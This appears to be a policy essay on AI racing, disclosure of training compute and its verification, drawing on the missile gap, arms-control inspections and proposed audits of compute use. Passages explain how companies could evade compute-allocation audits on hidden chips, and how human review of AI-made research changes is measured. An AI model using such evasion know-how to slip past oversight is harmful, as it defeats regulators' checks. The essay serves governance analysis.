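There is some evidence that news of progress makes AI companies hurry. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The rumours included no compute figure, but they suggested that someone was close to a valuable result, and OpenAI evidently thought it could get there too.

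### Does trying harder mean taking less care?

Racing reduces safety only if safety work slows a developer down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states this condition explicitly. It gives each side a score for security:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The factor ψ is positive, so a side that pauses becomes less secure if its rival continues. If work on alignment (making an AI system behave as intended) slows the growth of capability, both sides cut that work to the minimum. Otherwise, they don't necessarily do so.

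Some safety work probably slows developers down. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities delays its release and takes up staff and chips that could be used to improve the next model. Other safety work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, makes the product better, so a developer in a hurry has less reason to cut it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing takes time and resources away from safety research, makes rivals less able to cooperate on it, and encourages secrecy. If so, a lack of public information may partly result from the race, and publishing more would not by itself remove the competitive pressure.

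A developer that knows it is ahead can use its lead to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more care when its lead is larger. Anthropic's delay of its next large pretraining run may be an example, although its chief executive had already called for a slowdown.

### The missile gap: racing against a mistaken estimate

In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Weeks later, it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite (RealClearHistory, *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare*, 2021). American intelligence had missed nearly every important Soviet missile advance of the period, according to the National Security Archive (2020).

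Politicians and the public came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, and called its supposed lead the "missile gap". CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) describes how the official estimates changed:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could reach 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
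| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |

Even the last estimate was somewhat high. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true number in 1961 at four, when the United States had 40.

American analysts knew a good deal about the quality of Soviet missiles because they could monitor the test flights, but they knew very little about production. According to a draft briefing from February 1961, they would have preferred not to estimate numbers at all, but thought the threat too serious to leave them out. Because the Soviet Union was so secretive, they did not treat the lack of evidence for a large force as evidence that there wasn't one. British analysts made more accurate ICBM estimates from much the same raw intelligence, so the Americans' assumptions also contributed to their errors.

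Someone who tests a rival's AI model today has a similar problem, because the tests show what the model can do but not how much compute went into it. The CIA's 1960 projection was about 6 to 20 times its later estimate, and outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he wanted the Americans to believe they were too far behind to compete. Instead, the United States built missiles faster. The researchers suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by revealing its true capabilities in a way others could trust.

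This may be too hopeful, because accurate information didn't end the race. Aircraft and satellite photographs helped settle the missile gap question in 1961, according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, but the United States still had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. The Soviet Union kept building too, even though it now had good reason to feel discouraged. An American estimate published by the State Department put the Soviet total at 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964.

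Ignorance of a rival's position therefore helped to start this missile race, which continued even after that position was known. A country that was far behind could still make itself much safer by adding missiles, and there was no single prize that the leader could win and keep. The case is better evidence about how hard rivals compete than about how careful they are, since a country can build more missiles without making each one more dangerous.

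Albert Einstein described a similar mistake in the race for the atomic bomb. He had urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research, but said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

### Information that allows restraint can also expose a country

Rivals that want to slow down together need to know whether the other side is keeping its promise. Limits on AI development would require this kind of verification, including the limits based on pretraining loss that OpenAI proposed in 2026. But Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the inspections used to verify compliance can also help one side attack the other.

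In one model of arms control, one state promises not to build weapons and another checks. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the agreement. For example, if deterring cheating required at least a 70% chance of detection, but any access that gave inspectors more than a 50% chance also showed them how to destroy the other side's defences, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

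Iraq is their clearest example. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office responsible for his personal security. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office because it had also been in charge of hiding the weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance to inspections as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and their suspicion contributed to the 2003 war.

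Some weapons are easier to limit because rivals can count them without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so only inspections could have provided enough assurance of compliance. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

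Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type, without learning the technical details of the missiles that were still allowed.

Like warships, training compute requires large amounts of physical equipment and can be measured. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives this measurability as a reason to base checks on compute. But the same chips can train a model or serve customers, much as a factory could make civilian or military aircraft. The board warns that the trade-off between verification and secrecy is sharpest where basic facts, such as the location of data centres or their computing capacity, could reveal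 other strategic secrets.

An enemy couldn't choose targets from a total such as 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but it might be able to from the evidence needed to prove that total, which could include the addresses of data centres, their power supplies and the layout of their networks. A country could therefore have good reason to refuse the inspections that would make others believe its compute figure, even if it has little reason to hide the figure itself.

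### What changes when the signal is compute?

In the race models with public information, each side knows how capable the other is. Training compute is a much less reliable measure of capability, and can even rank two rivals in the wrong order. Suppose that Laboratory A trains its model with 1 × 10^26 FLOP and Laboratory B uses 3 × 10^26, but A's methods are four times as efficient. B would need 4 × 10^26 FLOP to match A's model, so A has the better model despite using less compute. If both laboratories judged by compute alone, they would think B was well ahead, and B might relax while A hurried.

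This mistake is less likely when both models are on sale, because each laboratory can test the other's. The compute figure then matters mainly because it affects whether the follower thinks it can close the gap.

A high compute figure reported by the leader may discourage a distant follower that can't get enough chips, such as a small company or a laboratory under export controls. A surprisingly low figure may persuade the follower to try again. The patent-race models suggest that a high figure would reduce racing, but a hostile government might respond to it by spending more.

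The danger is greatest when the two laboratories are nearly equal, because the one behind may see a compute figure and expect to overcome a lead that had looked secure. A laboratory that trails on tests may learn that its competitor is ahead because it used more chips, not because it has better methods. If the laboratory can afford the chips, the competitor may expect it to catch up, and rush its next release. The effect is smaller if both already had good estimates of each other's compute.

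A law that made every large developer publish its training compute would also show the leader how much its followers had used. If they had used more than the leader to train weaker models, the leader might feel able to spend longer on safety. But if a follower had almost matched the leader with a quarter of the compute, it could overtake the leader as soon as it got more chips. The leader would then have a reason to hurry that it could not have learned from test results alone.

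A compute threshold can make disclosure one-sided. Developers above it would have to publish their training compute, while an efficient follower below it could read those figures without publishing its own. The leader would then have to guess how close that follower was, much as American analysts had to guess at Soviet missile production.

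## Can regulators be informed without informing rivals?

A regulator can learn a developer's exact training compute without rivals learning anything, as long as the developer reports it in confidence or an auditor checks it, and nobody leaks or steals the figure. Rivals learn something from any published version, even a range or an industry total. But the public needs published figures to tell how much of AI's progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods.

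### What each design tells a rival

Suppose again that a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a rival would need 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP to match it. The rival's methods are therefore four times less efficient. But the rival's estimate of the developer's compute could be ten times too high or too low, so its estimate of the efficiency gap could be anywhere from 0.4 to 40, where a value below 1 would mean the rival's methods were better. The table shows how far each design narrows that range.

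| Design | What the regulator learns | Efficiency gap, as far as the rival can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figure reported in confidence | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.4 to 40 |
| Outside auditor checks the figure | The auditor's answers to its questions | 0.4 to 40 |
| Public statement that the model passed 10^26 FLOP | Only that | 0.4 to 12 |
| Public total for five developers | The total, or every figure if the regulator adds them up | 1.1 to 40 |
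| Public band of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | The band | 1.2 to 12 |
| Exact figure published after 18 months | 3 × 10^26 FLOP, long after release | 4, but out of date |
| Exact figure published at once | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 |

An exact figure is most useful to a regulator, which can compare it with test results and see how a developer's efficiency changes between models. An auditor might instead report only that the total is above 10^26 FLOP and includes reinforcement learning. The exact figure then never leaves the company, but the regulator has to send the auditor back whenever it has another question. An auditor that works for several developers will also know each one's figure, so spies may be as interested in it as in a regulator.

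If the developer states that the model passed 10^26 FLOP, the rival learns that the efficiency gap is at most a factor of 12. The rival can learn more when there is no statement. If the developer had trained the same model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have had nothing to declare, and a rival that trusted every developer to declare would know that its own methods were at least 12 times less efficient. A public list of models above a threshold therefore reveals most about efficient developers whose models are missing from it.

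Even an industry total can inform a rival, because each contributor can subtract its own figure. Suppose the largest runs of five developers add up to 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, and the rival's own run took 8 × 10^26. The other four add up to 1.1 × 10^27, so none of them used more than that. If the rival would need 1.2 × 10^27 to match the developer's model, it knows that its methods are less efficient than the developer's. With only two developers, subtraction would give the rival the developer's exact figure.

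The rival learns the same thing from the band, because the band's upper limit of 10^27 FLOP is less than the rival would need. It could not learn this from a band of 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. To choose a safe width, the regulator would have to guess how well rivals can already estimate the figure. Very wide bands would also be of little use to the public, since a developer could quadruple its training compute every year for three years and stay in the same band.

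Delay protects the developer only if it lasts long enough for rivals to catch up. If the rival's methods improve threefold a year, it will need about 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP to match the model after six months, which is more than twice the developer's figure. After 18 months it will need only 2.3 × 10^26. A regulator that wants to test a model before release can't wait that long, so it would need a confidential report as well.

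Publishing a compute figure for every version of a model can reveal more than any single figure. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning, and suggests that policymakers might regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models. If a developer reports 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP for one version and 3.4 × 10^26 for the next, built on the same base, a rival can subtract to learn that the extra training took 4 × 10^25 FLOP. One figure for the whole family would hide this difference.

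### The case for publishing the figure

On 7 December 2026, three days after McCandlish's statement about Claude, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler argued that AI companies should have to publish the training compute of their models. They began with the companies' promises. Sam Altman had said in September that OpenAI wanted "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei had written that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

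They compare the present with the Industrial Revolution. People at the time could see that the economy was changing, but not how far it would go. Growth from more people working longer hours would soon have reached a limit, while growth from machines and better methods could continue much further. In AI, compute corresponds to the extra workers. If compute explains most of the recent progress, some of the more dramatic forecasts become less likely. If know-how explains most of it, governments may have little time to react.

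Outside estimates of training compute are too rough to show how much it changed from one model to the next. Suppose a developer's previous model used 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP and its new one used 3 × 10^26. The exact figures show a fourfold increase, but if an outside estimate of each can be wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated change could be anything from a 25-fold fall to a 400-fold rise.

Epoch AI's researchers made a similar argument in 2023. In *Please Report Your Compute*, they asked AI researchers to publish their compute figures voluntarily, partly to separate the effect of scale from that of new algorithms, and offered a calculator to help. By late 2026 the leading companies had long since stopped publishing these figures, which explains why Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler want reporting to be mandatory.

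People at both OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the main objection, that such figures could help competitors. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler see "no good reason" to withhold the number, and stress that companies already have it and could publish it immediately. This shows that disclosure would take little work, but it doesn't address the concern about competition, because a rival that learned it was a factor of four behind would gain valuable information.

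A better answer to the competitive objection is that secrecy keeps more from the public than from competing laboratories, which can already estimate each other's compute more accurately. A law that applied to every large developer would also spread the disadvantage of disclosure and let each company see its rivals' figures, whereas a company that publishes alone gets nothing in return. The most efficient company would still lose more than it gained.

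Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's newsletter, objected that companies count FLOP in different ways, and that an operation on an old chip isn't worth the same as one on a new system. A law could define how to count them. The US Commerce Department's proposed rule, for example, would count a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. Differences between chips affect the time and cost of training more than they affect the number of operations.

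In the newsletter, Ritchie writes that hardly anyone outside the companies and "a handful of regulators" can tell where progress comes from. This may overestimate how much regulators know. The EU requires developers to hand over the exact compute total only on request, California doesn't require it at all, and the US quarterly reports never began.

Because the question concerns a trend over several years, the public could answer much of it with old figures. But with an 18-month delay, readers in December 2026 would have figures only for models released up to June 2025. They would have no compute data for 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss started to fall much faster, so they couldn't tell whether larger runs or better methods were responsible.

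### Verified reports on how companies use their chips

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, wants companies to report a different kind of figure. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that they regularly report how they divide all their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He calls this a first step toward "pacing", which means delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability.

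*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report its compute use. The company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. It would convert usage on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories. Every two weeks it would publish the percentage of compute used by each category, along with its methods, unresolved discrepancies and an estimate of the error. An auditor would verify the result.

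The hardest part is deciding what counts as research into capabilities. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. They admit that they can't define this sharply. Their example of a company that isn't holding back looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
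| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% |

Capabilities work therefore takes 66% in total. In their example of a company that is pacing, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

A rival could learn little from these percentages about the training compute of any one model. If a company had the equivalent of 1 million H100s, 66% of its compute over 90 days would be about 1.4 billion chip-hours. The invented run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP took about 210 million chip-hours, or 15% of that, and the report would not separate it from the company's other research. The rival would learn more about strategy, such as whether the company was moving chips from serving customers to research. Some of this is already public. Epoch AI found from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers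 in 2025, and Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own allocation.

Lifland thinks nearly every agreement to slow down would need such reports, unless it required the chips to be switched off. He argues that a company could get around almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Auditors must therefore confirm both that the chips they can see are doing what the company says and that the company has no others.

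This applies even to limits that don't mention compute. Suppose companies agree to wait two months before using a new model for their own research. An auditor would have to check that none of the company's internal jobs used the model, and that the company wasn't serving it to an outside customer that did the research and passed back the results. OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining loss have the same weakness, because a company could train a better model on hidden chips and never report its loss.

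Lifland also warns against delaying only large training runs. Researchers would keep finding better methods, and the company could apply them all at once when the delay ended. He calls this a "software overhang". China could also steal the unused methods, or they could spread in other ways. Slowing the research itself would avoid both problems, but it requires a limit on research compute and someone to check compliance.

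His argument is convincing for agreements between companies or countries that don't trust each other, although he rates his confidence as only "medium". A weaker arrangement could rely on whistleblowers or on a company's wish to keep its promises. The Institute for Progress proposes conditional pacing. If automated AI research passes a danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources to safety work or to spreading the benefits of AI. Someone would still have to check that the resources had moved.

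The audits may not be accurate enough for every purpose. Dean and Larsen say their basic method couldn't withstand determined cheating, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a company with 1 million H100s could hide 60,000 of them. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, these would perform:

60,000 × (0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14) × (7.776 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

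That is more than McCandlish's upper limit for most of the Claude models released in 2026. An auditor could therefore show that a company had cut capabilities research from 66% to roughly 20% of its compute, but not that it had refrained from training a new frontier model.

Under the proposal, companies could send the audited percentages to a regulator in confidence. Lifland would like the public to see the allocation but considers this less necessary than the verification. Dean and Larsen prefer publication through a channel with penalties for false statements. They would begin with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law. They expect chief executives and boards would check the numbers carefully themselves to be sure the company wasn't lying.

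### Confidential filings on automated research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposes that companies report to the federal government how far AI is taking over AI development. DiMolfetta (2026) covered the proposal in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* in late October, while a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), explains how the reporting would work.

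The rules would cover a developer that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The developer in the example would qualify, since its run took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $420 million. The regulator would have to review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a test based on what models can do.

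ARI borrowed the timetable from the reports that American companies file for investors. Each developer would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how much of its research is done by AI. The filings would give the share of compute that AI systems use for autonomous work, and the share of that work that humans review. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time AI had replaced, but only to supplement figures that an examiner could check.

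The regulator would also ask whether human oversight was meaningful. If an AI system made 10,000 changes to a training program in a day and a supervisor read 50 of them, the developer would report a review rate of 0.5%. The developer would also have to say whether the supervisor had enough time and information to judge the changes, and whether people could step in before it used the changes.

ARI singles out automated research because it could speed up progress towards every other dangerous ability, and because human oversight weakens as automation grows. The companies also hold most of the evidence about whether AI can keep improving itself, and they have commercial reasons to keep it private.

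Most of the filings would stay confidential and be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets people request government records. Developers would publish summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive. The government would publish a combined report every year. Since the scheme would cover only a "handful" of developers, officials would have to make sure that none of them could work out a competitor's data by subtracting its own.

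Quarterly filings under ARI's scheme would show a regulator whether automation had sped up a company's research, which a training total would not. A company could double the speed of its research this way and still train its next model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. But if the filings leaked, they would also be more valuable to a rival than the total, because they would show which parts of a competitor's research AI could already do.

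Under ARI's proposal, developers would be penalized for knowingly lying, but not for a truthful disclosure alone. If a filing raised concerns, the government could examine the company's records itself or send an accredited private firm. To keep these firms independent, the proposal would have developers pay the firms' fees into a fund run by the regulator, and would cap the share of revenue a firm could earn from any one developer. It would also restrict staff from moving between examiners and developers, which would make it harder for someone to carry one company's secrets to another.

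### Can regulators keep the files safe?

Confidential reports are only as secure as the authority that stores them. In October 2026, the European Commission detected a serious AI-assisted cyberattack. Lyon (2026), in *LIVE*, cites Politico as reporting that the attack disrupted the Commission for ten days and affected the systems that handle staff payslips, leave and medical claims. Euronews' *EU Commission hit by large-scale cyberattack with data leakage unknown* (2026) reported that experts were still assessing in mid-November whether the attackers had obtained sensitive personal information.

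Days later, the Commission warned users of its training website, EU Academy, about a data leak (ABC News, *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack*, 2026). The attackers had exposed names and email addresses, and the Commission suspended access to the site (Kovacs, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*, 2026).

None of these reports mentions the AI Office's files, which the Commission may keep on better-protected systems. But the Commission took weeks to find out what the attackers had exposed. If the attackers had reached a developer's compute figure, a rival might have had it for some time before the developer found out.

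The US Commerce Department also had a breach in 2023, when hackers linked to China got into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary. The following year, the department proposed that AI companies notify it by email of large training runs, though it also asked for advice on storing the data.

Each additional copy increases the risk. Suppose any organisation that holds a figure has a 5% chance of losing it to spies in a given year, independently of the others. If only the developer holds it, the risk is 5%. If a US agency and the European Commission hold copies too, the risk that at least one of them loses it is:

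1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14%

Someone who stole a training-compute total would learn the same thing as if it had been published, a fourfold efficiency gap but not the methods behind it, while the public would learn nothing. Stolen files about future training plans or security measures could do more harm, because they could help an attacker decide when and how to steal the model itself. A regulator could therefore store the totals separately from these files and delete each total once it had served its purpose.

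A regulator can also avoid holding the compute figure. Officials could read it at the developer's office without taking a copy, or rely on an auditor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also describes confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips. A developer and an inspector agree on a program, each supplies private data, and both see only the result. Such a program could check the developer's training logs and reveal only whether total compute was above 10^26 FLOP. The board warns that the technique probably wouldn't be secure against every state.

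Another option is tamper-detecting power meters, which could show how much energy the chips used without revealing what they were calculating. Experts disagree about whether countries that distrust each other could rely on checks built into hardware. The estimates the board cites range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

For an American developer, the European Commission is a foreign authority. The US government does not control a figure once the Commission has it, and EU law allows officials to share it with national authorities and, under confidentiality agreements, with regulators outside the EU. The Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry. It must keep the figures secret, but its officials could still use what they learned about American companies' efficiency when deciding how much computing power Europe needs. The US Commerce Department had a similar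 double role under the 2023 executive order.

American policy may sharpen this conflict. In October 2026 the Trump administration was operating an unpublished framework for the release of AI models, and it was unclear whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A ban on sharing models wouldn't necessarily cover compute figures. But if the United States did restrict those figures, a developer that complied could face an EU fine for withholding them. The United States and the EU could avoid this by agreeing on an auditor they both trust. The auditor would check the total in the United States and send the Commission only the answer it needs.
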